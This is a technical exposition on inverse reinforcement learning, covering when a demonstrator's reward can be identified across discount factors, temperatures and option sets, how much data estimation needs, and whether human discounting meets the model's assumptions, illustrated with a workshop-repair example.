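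If someone else chooses the tasks, the observer may never be able to identify the reward. If the same task comes up every day, for example, the observer learns nothing after the first demonstration, although copying it is enough to do that task well. Amin and colleagues therefore count how often a learner acts noticeably worse than the demonstrator wants, with each such mistake prompting a new demonstration. Their algorithm keeps a set of plausible rewards, acts on the one at its centre, and uses each new demonstration to shrink the set. For a problem with d unknown payoffs and a tolerance of ε, the number of mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), however the tasks are chosen and even if the learner never identifies the reward.

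## Can any of these changes fix the scale and zero point of the reward?

Changing the discount factor, the deadline or the menu cannot fix the scale of a private reward, because none of these changes introduces known units. Amin and colleagues' experimenter could learn the scale because the added bonuses were in known units. Amin and Singh recover a reward up to scale and a constant shift, whereas Cao and colleagues, who compare two discount factors, recover one up to a constant shift alone. The scale in Cao and colleagues' result comes from the temperature λ, which their observer knows from the start, rather than from the second discount factor.

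### Multiplying reward and temperature together

Suppose a demonstrator with reward r and temperature λ has values v and long-run values Q. Multiply r and λ by the same positive number k. If the values are also multiplied by k, the long-run values become kQ, and

kλ log Σ exp(kQ(s,a)/(kλ)) = kλ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = kv(s)

So kv solves the new planning problem. The policy depends only on (Q − v)/λ, in which k cancels, so the demonstrator behaves exactly as before. This argument works for any γ, and it still works when actions are removed, because that only shortens the sum. With a deadline, the same step applies to each period in turn, starting from a terminal payoff of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by k.

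Knowing that the terminal payoff is some other function g(s) doesn't help at a single discount factor. The reward kr − (k − 1)(g − γT_a g) with temperature kλ gives the same behaviour as r with temperature λ, because the shaping term compensates for g not being multiplied by k.

We can therefore infer payoffs from behaviour only in units of the demonstrator's noise. In the economists' model with λ = 1, a payoff of 1 is about 0.8 standard deviations of the unseen shocks. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) finds the same ambiguity in two-player games.

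For many purposes, any value of λ will do. If the observer assumes twice the true temperature, the inferred payoffs are all doubled too, but the two errors cancel in predictions for the same demonstrator. Virk and colleagues tested this in simulated games by assuming reward sizes that were wrong by factors from 0.1 to 10. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, but estimates of the relative importance of the reward's features remained accurate.

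The error matters when a payoff with its own units is added to the problem. Suppose the workshop owner is offered a subsidy of 1 for each repair. With λ = 1, a myopic owner would go from repairing a worn machine 12% of the time to 27%. An observer who had assumed λ = 2 would have estimated her other payoffs at twice their size, and would predict only 18%. More data from before the subsidy would not correct this. In simulations for *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), when the noise was fixed at a wrong value, the errors in the estimated utilities changed little as the number of comparisons grew.

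### Two demonstrators with different temperatures

Suppose two demonstrators share a reward and transition probabilities but have different unknown temperatures, λ1 and λ2. The observer knows their discount factors, which also differ. Setting the two versions of the reward formula equal gives

λ1 log π1(a|s) + v1(s) − γ1 T_a v1(s) = λ2 log π2(a|s) + v2(s) − γ2 T_a v2(s)

These are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| + 2 unknowns. Every term contains an unknown, so multiplying a solution by any positive number gives another solution. The constant shift also gives another solution. The rank is therefore at most 2|S|. When it reaches 2|S|, only the common scale and the constant are undetermined, so the observer learns the ratio of the temperatures but not their size.

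In the workshop, the ratio of the owners' temperatures is easy to find, because the future affects each owner's log-odds of running equally in both states. The payoff advantage of running over repairing is 5 for a good machine and 2 for a worn one, so an owner's log-odds differ by 3/λ between the two states. Suppose the myopic owner has λ = 1 and the far-sighted owner has λ = 2. The myopic owner's log-odds of running are then 5 and 2, a difference of 3, and the far-sighted owner's are 1.57 and 0.07, a difference of 1.5. The far-sighted owner's temperature must therefore be twice the myopic owner's. But temperatures of 10 and 20, with payoffs ten times as large, would produce the same choices.

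Estimating the ratio of the owners' temperatures uses up one of the restrictions an observer could use to test whether they share a reward. The workshop has only one restriction, which is that the gap between the owners' log-odds must be the same in both states. The gap is 3.43 for a good machine and 1.93 for a worn one. An observer who assumed equal temperatures would wrongly conclude that no shared reward fits. An observer who allowed the temperatures to differ could no longer test whether the reward is shared. With 100 states and 5 actions, 300 of the 301 restrictions would remain.

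An observer who places no restrictions on the reward can't recover the ratio if some function u of the next state accounts for all the differences in immediate payoff, so that r(s,a) − r(s,b) = (T_a − T_b)u for every state and pair of actions. This is always true when the reward depends only on the state, because u = 0 satisfies the equation. A myopic demonstrator with such a reward chooses at random whatever its temperature, so its temperature can't be inferred from its choices.

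The same is true of one-off choices. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) estimates the ratios between several judges' reliabilities from their choices, assuming that the judges have the same utilities. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves that if enough of the judges' comparisons overlap, the observer can recover the reward up to a scale factor and an added constant, and the judges' reliabilities up to one common factor. *Nested logit* (2026) covers a model in which one person's noise varies between groups of options. The analyst must fix exactly one noise scale in this model, however many levels of groups there are.

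In Hosseini and colleagues' model, the common factor can be negative, because some judges may systematically prefer the worse option. Reversing the signs of the reward and of every judge's reliability leaves all the choices unchanged. Their training method chooses the sign by following the majority of judges. In simulations, it found the right sign in all 200 runs with three reliable judges and one contrary judge, but never found it with one reliable judge and three contrary ones. For a noisy-optimal demonstrator, assuming that λ is positive fixes the sign.

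### Comparing strength of preference

The ratio of temperatures depends on assuming that both demonstrators' payoffs are the same size. Without that assumption, the far-sighted owner might be just as precise as the myopic one but care half as much about everything. Observing both owners at more discount factors, deadlines or menus would not distinguish a difference in precision from a difference in payoff size, because each owner's choices reveal only payoffs divided by temperature. For the same reason, their choices can't show which owner would gain more from a better machine.

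Luce and Raiffa (1957) similarly argued that comparing two people's utilities requires some "outside thing" that both can measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, turn this into a definition. Utilities are comparable if there is a common unit, such as a quantity of some good, and adding t units always raises everyone's utility by t. They do not claim that equal numbers then mean equal feelings. Several units may satisfy the definition and lead to different conclusions about what is best for society, so choosing between them requires a further economic or ethical judgement.

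### When a constant shift changes behaviour

With N steps left before a deadline, adding c to every reward raises the value of every state by c(1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)). As in problems without a deadline, the increase is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, so it cancels when actions are compared, for every discount factor and action set.

A constant c added to every reward does not cancel if the demonstrator can end the process, because the demonstrator then controls how many times it collects c. Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one whose reward is always 0, so a constant shift cannot apply there. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that constant shifts are harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. For example, adding 1 to the payoff of every road adds 3 to a route with three roads and 5 to a route with five,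 so drivers would choose the second route more often than before.

Suppose a worker with γ = 0.9 can stay in a job for a payoff of 1 a day or leave for a single payoff of 5 and nothing afterwards. Staying forever is worth 10, so an always-optimal worker stays. If we subtract 0.6 from both payoffs, staying forever is worth 4 and leaving is worth 4.4, so the worker leaves.

A noisy-optimal worker's choices can reveal the daily payoff r exactly, with no undetermined constant. The probability of leaving gives the value of being in the job, v = 5 − λ log π(leave). The reward formula then becomes

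r = λ log π(stay) + (1 − γ)[5 − λ log π(leave)]

If the worker leaves with probability 10% each day, r = 0.5 + 0.125λ. With λ = 1, the daily payoff is therefore 0.625.

If the observer doesn't know λ, they can infer it from a second worker with the same payoffs and temperature. Suppose this worker has γ = 0.8 and leaves with probability 42.2% each day, which gives r = 1 − 0.375λ. Only λ = 1 and r = 0.625 satisfy both equations. Here two discount factors do fix the scale, but only because the observer knows two payoffs: 5 for leaving and 0 afterwards. If the payoff for leaving were unknown, the observer could infer only that it is 5λ and that the daily payoff is 0.625λ, and workers with other discount factors would provide no further information.

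Two known payoffs, if they differ, are generally enough to fix the scale and zero point of a reward that the observer has otherwise recovered. Analysts sometimes set these payoffs by convention. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) sets the utilities at the two ends of the range to 0 and 1, which makes it possible to estimate how sensitive a decision-maker is to differences in utility. This convention makes the range of utilities the same for everyone by definition, so it can't show whether one person has more at stake than another.

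### Payoffs that depend on the next state

These changes also can't determine how an action's reward varies with the next state. Suppose half of all repairs fail. A repair with a reward of −1 either way has the same expected reward as one with a reward of 9 if it succeeds and −11 if it fails. The two produce the same behaviour under every discount factor, deadline and action set, because none of these changes the chance of success. For an action with m possible next states, m − 1 numbers remain undetermined in this way.

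*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that which shaping changes are undetectable from behaviour depends on the discount factor, while for redistributions this depends only on the transition probabilities. A second discount factor can therefore rule out shaping without ruling out any redistribution.

Redistribution matters when the transition probabilities change. If 80% of repairs succeeded, the expected payoff would still be −1 in the first case but would rise to 5 in the second. An observer who could recover the expected payoff at both success rates could work out the separate payoffs for success and failure. But the observer can't get those expected payoffs from the results for two environments, because those results assume that r(s,a) is the same in both.

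### Using money as the unit

A payoff of known size can supply the missing scale, and money is the usual choice. If a subsidy of £100 per repair lowers a myopic owner's log-odds of running a worn machine by 1, her temperature λ is £100. Without a subsidy, the observer could use the owner's accounts. Behaviour under two discount factors shows that running a good machine pays 3λ more than running a worn one, so if the accounts show that it earns £300 more a day, λ is again £100.

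Economists who study travel often choose the unit this way. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that an analyst can fix the size of the noise and estimate the weight on cost, or fix the weight on cost at −1 and estimate the size of the noise. The two approaches describe the same model and fit the data equally well. Either way, dividing the weight on travel time by the weight on cost gives the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. The temperature cancels in the division, so the analyst doesn't need to know the scale to calculate this amount.

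Interpreting the result as the size of a preference requires several assumptions:

- The money has to account for the whole difference in payoff. If a worn machine is also unpleasant to use, the £300 understates the difference and the inferred temperature is too low.
- An extra pound has to be worth the same whatever the amount. A subsidy that is large compared with the owner's income may not meet this condition.
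- Prices must not vary with unobserved influences on choice. Tran and colleagues say that an estimated value of travel time needs this assumption. If toll roads are also safer, for example, drivers will seem to care less about cost than they do.

Asking people what they would pay requires a further assumption about noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that if we assume only that the noise in choices and in stated valuations averages zero, choices and valuations can differ in any pattern even when the underlying preferences are the same. An analyst therefore can't assume that a temperature estimated from one also applies to the other.

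Money is a weaker basis for comparing people, because a pound may matter more to one person than to another. In one of Hess's models, income affects sensitivity to cost but not to time. Suppose someone's income halves, which doubles their sensitivity to cost. They will then pay half as much to save an hour, even though the hour matters just as much to them. If we used pounds as a common unit, we would wrongly conclude that they care half as much about their time.

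The same problem affects money-metric utilities, which express well-being as an amount of money at reference prices. In an example from Caradonna and Raines, two tax reforms raise the same revenue, but summing money-metric utilities ranks the reforms in the opposite order from summing utilities that meet their definition of comparability.

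## How accurately can the reward be recovered from limited data?

The identification results so far assume that the observer knows the policies and the transition probabilities exactly. In practice, the observer estimates both by counting observed actions and transitions, and the estimates are always slightly off. Two demonstrators' estimated policies then satisfy the equations for a shared reward only approximately, so the observer looks for the reward that comes closest to satisfying them. How far this reward is from the true one depends on how much the calculation magnifies the estimation errors.

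### When the discount factors are close

The last step in recovering the first demonstrator's values, v1, from w = γ1 v1 − γ2 v2 and d = v1 − v2 is to divide w − γ2 d by γ1 − γ2. This step multiplies an error in w by about 1.4 if the discount factors are 0.95 and 0.25, as in Cao and colleagues' numerical test, and by 100 if they are 0.95 and 0.94. It multiplies an error in d by γ2/(γ1 − γ2), so errors in d matter less when the second demonstrator is nearly myopic.

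Demonstrators with similar discount factors behave almost identically, so the observer has to tell them apart from a tiny difference in behaviour. A noisy-optimal workshop owner with λ = 1 repairs a worn machine 54.1% of the time if γ is 0.95 and 53.7% of the time if γ is 0.94. If γ is 0.25, she repairs it 21.3% of the time.

Suppose the observer knows the transition probabilities and wants to know how much more it pays to repair a good machine than a worn one. The true difference is 0. The last column shows how many choices the observer must record, for each owner and each state of the machine, to estimate it with a standard error of 0.1:

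| First owner's γ | Second owner's γ | 1/(γ1 − γ2) | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1.05 | 2,900 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 3,500 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 6,700 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 20 | 560,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 100 | 14 million |

When the discount factors are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the data needed. With only 3,500 choices, the last pair would give a standard error of 6.3, more than the difference between any two payoffs in the workshop.

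### Measuring how fragile the equations are

Errors also grow if the demonstrator's actions have little effect on the next state. If repairing the machine instead of running it raised the chance of a good machine tomorrow by only 10 percentage points, w would have a tenth of its present effect on the log-odds. The same error in the log-odds would then make the error in w ten times as large, before dividing by γ1 − γ2.

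Cao and colleagues suggest measuring the combined effect with the singular values of the equations' matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Here the input is a change in the two value functions, and the output is the resulting change in the difference between the demonstrators' log-probabilities. The smallest singular value is always 0, because a constant shift has no effect on behaviour. The second smallest measures how much the hardest change to detect affects behaviour. The equations are fragile if the largest singular value is many times the second smallest. For the workshop owners, this ratio is about 4 with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, and about 380 with 0.95 and 0.94.

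In their 2024 paper on transferability, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use angles instead. The reward changes that one demonstrator's behaviour cannot reveal form a flat space, and the rank test checks whether two demonstrators' spaces share anything besides the constants. With the constants removed, the angle between the two spaces measures how close they are to sharing more. They compare demonstrators in different environments, but the same measure works for demonstrators with different discount factors. In the workshop, the angle is 29.5° for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, and 0.3° for 0.95 and 0.94.

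They give an example in which the rank condition holds but the observer can still infer the opposite of the true reward. There are two states, and the demonstrator receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, this probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. Any positive β satisfies the rank condition. But the demonstrators have so little influence over the next state that their behaviour is also nearly optimal for the opposite reward, which gives −1 in state 1.

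Now suppose that, in a third environment, the demonstrator can choose to stay in state 0 or to move to state 1 for good. A planner with the opposite reward mostly stays in state 0, and loses 4.81 out of an attainable value of about 16.2. (The published formula gives the choice in state 1 instead, but the published loss matches this version.)

### Checking the rank condition with estimated transitions

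The rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, which can make an ambiguous problem look identifiable. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a test with a safety margin. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, measured by the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the difference. Let σ be the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix built from the estimates. The true matrix satisfies the rank condition if

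σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ1, γ2)

If σ is smaller, the test is inconclusive.

They also bound the error after N samples of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

|S| √(log(|S||A|/δ)/(2N)) + 2(|S| + 1) log(|S||A|/δ)/(3N)

The first term dominates when N is large, so halving ε takes about four times as many samples. An earlier bound cited in the paper would have required sixteen times as many.

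For a problem like the workshop, these formulas require about 140 samples of each action in each state for 95% confidence if the discount factors are 0.95 and 0.25, and about 600,000 if they are 0.95 and 0.94. The second figure is misleading, because when only the discount factor differs, the size of the difference doesn't affect whether the reward is identified. The observer can apply the same reasoning to the simpler matrix of differences T_a1 − T_a, which does not contain the discount factors, and about 23 samples are then enough for either pair. With the closer pair, the observer would quickly know that the reward is identified in principle, but would still need millions of choices to estimate it.

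### Actions the demonstrator rarely takes

The formula for the reward contains λ log π(a|s), and the logarithm of a small probability is hard to estimate. The myopic workshop owner repairs a good machine 0.67% of the time. In 1,000 observations of a good machine, she repairs it about seven times, so the standard error of the estimated log-probability is about 0.39. She repairs a worn machine 12% of the time, and the standard error from 1,000 observations is 0.09. With 300 observations of a good machine, there is a 13% chance that she never repairs it, in which case the estimated probability is 0 and the formula gives a payoff of minus infinity.

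The data needed to estimate an action's reward grow exponentially with how much worse the action is than the alternatives. With two actions and λ = 1, a demonstrator takes an action that is worse by 5 about once in 150 choices, and one that is worse by 10 about once in 22,000.

An analyst can avoid infinite payoffs by assuming a minimum probability for every action. But that minimum then determines the inferred payoff of any action the demonstrator never took. Lowering the minimum from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the inferred payoff by 2.3.

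Errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions need not make the value functions inaccurate, because the observer can give more weight to choices in which every action is common. The figures in the first table assume the best such weighting. But the estimated payoff of a rare action still depends on that action's log-probability, and this payoff matters if a change in the environment makes the action attractive.

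### How fast the errors shrink

Recent statistical theory shows how quickly the error in the recovered reward shrinks with more data when the demonstrator is noisily optimal, but it does not cover the comparison of two discount factors. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) studies a single demonstrator whose discount factor and temperature are known. Many rewards fit the behaviour, so it estimates the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often they occur together in the demonstrator's behaviour. If a fixed number of parameters can describe the policy, the squared error falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps.

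More data brings the estimate closer to that reward, which may differ from the true one. For the workshop owner with γ = 0.9, that reward is 0.16 for running a good machine, −2.47 for repairing it, −0.21 for running a worn machine and 0.16 for repairing it. Even an estimate that matched it exactly would wrongly predict that an owner who always acts optimally keeps repairing when half of the repairs fail. Because of the weighting, a large error in the reward for a rare action barely affects the reported accuracy.

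With continuous states, the squared error shrinks more slowly, roughly as N^(−2β/(2β+d)), where d is the number of dimensions and β measures how smoothly the long-run values vary. If β is 2, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension and 316 times as much in six. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, which holds even if the observer knows the shaping function.

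*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* aims to recover the true reward, but assumes that it is a weighted sum of known features and that behaviour can reveal every weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n after n demonstrations with a fixed deadline. In deterministic environments, no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. They measure the error by its effect on behaviour, so the measured error can be small even when a weight that hardly affects behaviour is far off.

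Villin and colleagues, whose 1/n rate covers demonstrators in several environments, use the same measure to choose which environment to watch next. Choosing requires a rough estimate of the reward, so the observer first watches the demonstrator in every environment in turn. In their experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The environments differ in their transition probabilities but not in how the demonstrator discounts.

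For finitely many states and actions, the linear equations give a partial answer. If behaviour under two discount factors, γ1 and γ2, identifies the reward, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n once the sample size n is large. The constant of proportionality grows roughly as 1/(γ1 − γ2)² as the discount factors get closer together.

### Acting when several rewards remain

When more than one reward fits the data, most methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from what the observer wants to do with the reward and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. The observer can also use that loss to judge whether the data are good enough for the task.

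In one example, Alice travels along a three-lane road and values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The observer wants to know how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence, such as demonstrations and comparisons between routes, the rewards that still fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an answer based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 1.64. The worst-case loss of 0.82 is larger than the estimate of 0.2, so the evidence doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers.

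If the observer has to report one reward, the robust choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this centre may lie outside the set of candidates, so the robust choice may not fit the evidence. Their method also requires payoffs to be bounded, in their case between 0 and 1. Without bounds, shaping can make the candidates differ by any amount, and the worst-case loss can be infinite.

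### When a shorter horizon helps

Assuming a discount factor that is too low can improve predictions from few demonstrations. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an always-optimal demonstrator with true discount factor γ0. The observer learns a reward with a lower discount factor γ̂ and uses the same γ̂ to plan. They bound the resulting loss, judged by the true reward and γ0, by the sum of two terms. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the term for planning with the wrong discount factor is

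1/(1 − γ0) − 1/(1 − γ̂)

which falls to 0 as γ̂ approaches γ0. The other term is for errors in the learnt reward. It grows with γ̂ and shrinks as the observer collects more data, so a value below γ0 can give the smallest total.

Xu and colleagues explain the second term as overfitting, because a longer horizon makes more policies optimal for some reward, so a small sample is easier to fit by accident. They state that only one policy is possible at γ̂ = 0, but this is true only if the best immediate action in each state is fixed in advance, and an observer trying to learn the reward does not know that action. If the reward can depend freely on the action, every policy is possible at every discount factor, since a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else makes it optimal. Their explanation therefore needs some restriction on the reward.

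The bound is also too loose to account for small samples. With γ0 = 0.99, a policy can lose at most 100. But with 100 states and 100 observed choices, the bound at 95% confidence is above 99 for every γ̂.

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms, one based on linear programming and one on maximum entropy, in four types of grid environment with a true discount factor of 0.99. They tried 20 lower discount factors, learnt a reward with each from 80% of the data, and kept the discount factor whose policy best predicted the other 20%. For both algorithms and every amount of data, the best discount factor was below 0.99. With linear programming, the best discount factor fell sharply as data were added to a very small sample, then gradually rose.

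These tests count the states in which the learnt policy differs from the demonstrator's, in the same environment. They do not check whether the learnt reward is correct, and with an unrestricted reward a wrong discount factor can fit one demonstrator perfectly. A low γ̂ may therefore work well for imitation but badly for comparing demonstrators, which relies on the discount factors to separate present payoffs from future ones. Suppose an observer of the workshop owners, whose discount factors are 0.95 and 0.25, used 0.8 instead of 0.95. Even with exact policies, the observer would conclude that the payoff from repairing a good machine is 0.62 higher than from repairing a worn one, when the two are equal. With the correct discount factors, 3,500 choices per owner in each state are enough to reduce the standard error to 0.1, but no amount of data would remove the 0.62 error caused by the wrong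 discount factor.

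## Do real demonstrators meet the assumptions?

More data also can't help an observer whose model of the demonstrators is wrong. Learning a reward from people with different discount factors or different options relies on three assumptions: people discount exponentially, they differ only in patience, and losing an option changes neither their tastes nor the noise in their choices. Research on people gives reasons to doubt all three.

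### Discounting that is not exponential

Exponential discounting gives a payoff t steps away the weight γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, so each extra step of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens. At k = 1, a delay from today to tomorrow halves a payoff's weight, but a delay from day 10 to day 11 lowers it by 8%. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives an immediate payoff full weight and a later payoff, t steps away, the weight βδ^t, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, which is at most 1, measures present bias. When β = 1, this is the same as exponential discounting.

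Both alternatives allow people to change their minds as time passes. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, repeat Richard Thaler's example that people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. An exponential discounter never does this, because delaying both dates by a year multiplies both discounted payoffs by the same number.

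*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combines 86 studies and estimates the present-bias parameter β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) also finds present bias on average across 220 estimates, but the estimates vary widely, and the gap between money and other rewards weakens after a correction for selective reporting. If the gap is real, the same person discounts different payoffs at different rates, so no single γ describes her.

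### Planners who change their minds

A person whose preferences will change can plan in several ways. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates them with the example of a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1. At the next step, the member can either exercise, which gives −16 immediately and 30 one step later, or go home, which gives 0. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

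A naive planner doesn't foresee this, so she joins and then never exercises. A sophisticated planner foresees it and doesn't join. A resolute planner sticks to the original plan and exercises. An observer who assumes the naive planner discounts exponentially has to conclude that she gets some reward from a membership she doesn't use.

Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of noisy naive and sophisticated planners determines a reward only up to a form of potential shaping suited to their discounting. For example, subtracting 30 from both payoffs at the gym and adding 15 to the payoff of joining doesn't change what the hyperbolic planner does, whether she is naive or sophisticated, because she halves the later loss and the two changes cancel. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would join and exercise under the true payoffs, for a total of 8.9, but the changes would reduce the value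 of joining to −3.1, so she would stay away.

A reward that perfectly explains a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour can lead to wrong predictions about what an exponential discounter with the same tastes would do. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in almost any environment with a limited number of steps if the two people give different weights to a payoff one step away. If those weights are equal but later ones differ, it can still happen in some environments.

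The theorem covers a single demonstrator. It also applies to two exponential discounters with different values of γ, so the ambiguity isn't specific to hyperbolic discounting. A second demonstrator can still help if the observer knows how both discount.

### Present bias in the workshop

Suppose the far-sighted workshop owner is a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic planner with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.75. With λ = 1, her log-odds of running the machine are 1.58 lower than the myopic owner's, whether the machine is good or worn. An observer who knows β and δ can divide 1.58 by their product, 0.675, to get the correct difference in value between a good machine and a worn one, 2.34. The observer can then recover the correct payoffs up to a constant.

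An observer who treats her as an exponential discounter with γ = δ = 0.9 gets 1.75 instead. If the payoffs for a worn machine are set to their true values, the inferred payoffs for a good machine are both 0.78 too low. With γ = βδ = 0.675, they are 0.19 too low. So βδ is a better stand-in for her discount factor than δ, because it is the weight she gives to tomorrow when she chooses today.

Abbring and colleagues studied whether choices can reveal β and δ separately. As with exponential discounting, if payoffs are unrestricted, every pair of values fits the choices, even with an anchor action. If an action has the same payoff in two states, that pair of states gives a polynomial equation in β and δ. Two such pairs give two equations, which, apart from special cases, have finitely many solutions, at most |S|² when there is no deadline.

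With a deadline, the demonstrator's second-to-last choice depends on β and δ only through their product, because only one later step remains. The choice before that involves a payoff two steps away, weighted by βδ², so it can be used to estimate β and δ separately. But most terms in the equations still contain only the product, so the separate estimates are fragile.

Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people making three choices each, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Given exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both numbers. Across 100 simulated datasets, the estimates of β and δ spread out along a curve where their product stays near 0.4. An exponential model fitted to such data gave a discount factor of 0.40. The researchers also applied their method to margarine purchases, but withheld the present-bias results because the data were not cleared for release.

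They suggest looking instead for people who choose to restrict their own future options. The sophisticated planner at the gym, for example, would join if members had to exercise, because joining would then be worth 1. Schneider's method for inferring γ from restricted menus would give her a negative discount factor because she prefers fewer options, and here that would be evidence of present bias. A naive planner would not show this preference, because she expects to exercise anyway.

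### Do people differ only in patience?

People discount the future at different rates. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between hypothetical payments now and in the future. On a scale from 0 to 19, where higher scores mean steeper discounting, country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation, so an observer could find both patient and impatient people within one country.

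But their circumstances may differ too. Ruggeri and colleagues found steeper discounting where inflation or inequality was high, and less steep discounting among people with more financial assets, except the very wealthiest. If prices double within a year, 110 pesos next year buy only as much as 55 do now. Even a very patient person should then prefer 100 pesos today, and an observer who ignores inflation would wrongly conclude that she is impatient.

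Patience also depends on what people are waiting for. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes a study in which people's discount rates for health and money were only weakly correlated (coefficients from 0.06 to 0.28). Discount rates for other goods agree more closely. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* cites positive correlations between discount rates for food, money, music, films and books. A discount factor measured with money may therefore predict someone's choices about music reasonably well but their choices about medical treatment poorly.

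An observer could avoid differences between people by comparing one person's behaviour at different times, but only if that person's discounting changed while their tastes stayed the same. Discounting is partly a stable trait. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 between repeated measurements of the same people's delay discounting. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports correlations of 0.41 and 0.66 for two new measures. These imperfect correlations could reflect real change as well as measurement error.

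Conditions that change people's patience may also change their tastes. In *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, Skrynka and Vincent tested 50 students after a meal and after a 10-hour fast. They found that fasting made the students discount food, money and music more steeply, and that the effect was about twice as large for food as for the other two. Part of the effect on food could come from hunger making a meal today more valuable. If hunger doubles that value, someone who gives tomorrow's meal a weight of 0.9 will choose as if the weight were 0.45. A change in the value of food can't directly explain why the students also became less willing to wait for music, so their patience may have changed too.

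There is less evidence that people who differ in patience also differ in what they value. *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking* found that smokers discount food and entertainment more steeply than non-smokers, and confirmed earlier findings that they do the same with money. If smokers also enjoy cigarettes more than non-smokers would, an observer who assumes both groups have the same tastes will wrongly attribute the whole difference in smoking to patience. The study doesn't show how much of the difference comes from patience and how much from taste.

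### A taste that looks like patience

In the workshop, a small difference in taste can produce the same behaviour as a large difference in patience. Suppose one owner has γ = 0.9 and gets an extra reward of 0.22 each day the machine is good, because she takes pride in it. A second owner has γ = 0.99 and no such pride. With λ = 1, both repair a worn machine about 56% of the time and behave identically when the machine is good, so no amount of data on their choices would distinguish them. This happens because pride and a higher discount factor both raise the value of having a good machine tomorrow.

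If the observer has measured patience another way, such as with a questionnaire, a difference in taste leads them to infer the wrong payoffs. Suppose the observer knows that the proud owner's discount factor is 0.9 and compares her with a myopic owner who feels no pride. The observer would correctly infer how much the proud owner values each day with a good machine, but would wrongly assume that the myopic owner values it just as much.

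### When options disappear

The model also assumes Luce's axiom, under which adding or removing an option in a one-off choice leaves the odds between the others unchanged. People often violate this when options are similar. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the company paints half of its buses blue, the logit rule treats the blue bus as a third option equal to the other two and predicts that only a third of commuters will drive. But if commuters don't care about the colour, half will still drive and the rest will split between the red and blue buses.

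The same thing happens if an analyst records one action as two. The myopic owner repairs a worn machine 12% of the time. Suppose she uses two interchangeable mechanics equally often, and the analyst treats a repair by each as a separate action. If one mechanic retires, the model predicts that she will repair the machine only 6% of the time, though she would call the other mechanic instead.

This problem also affects the use of menus to measure patience. In the earlier example, a demonstrator learnt that choosing Y would leave her one option tomorrow instead of two, and the size of her reaction revealed γ. If tomorrow's options are a red bus and a blue bus, losing one doesn't matter to her, so she doesn't react. The formula then gives γ = 0, however patient she is.

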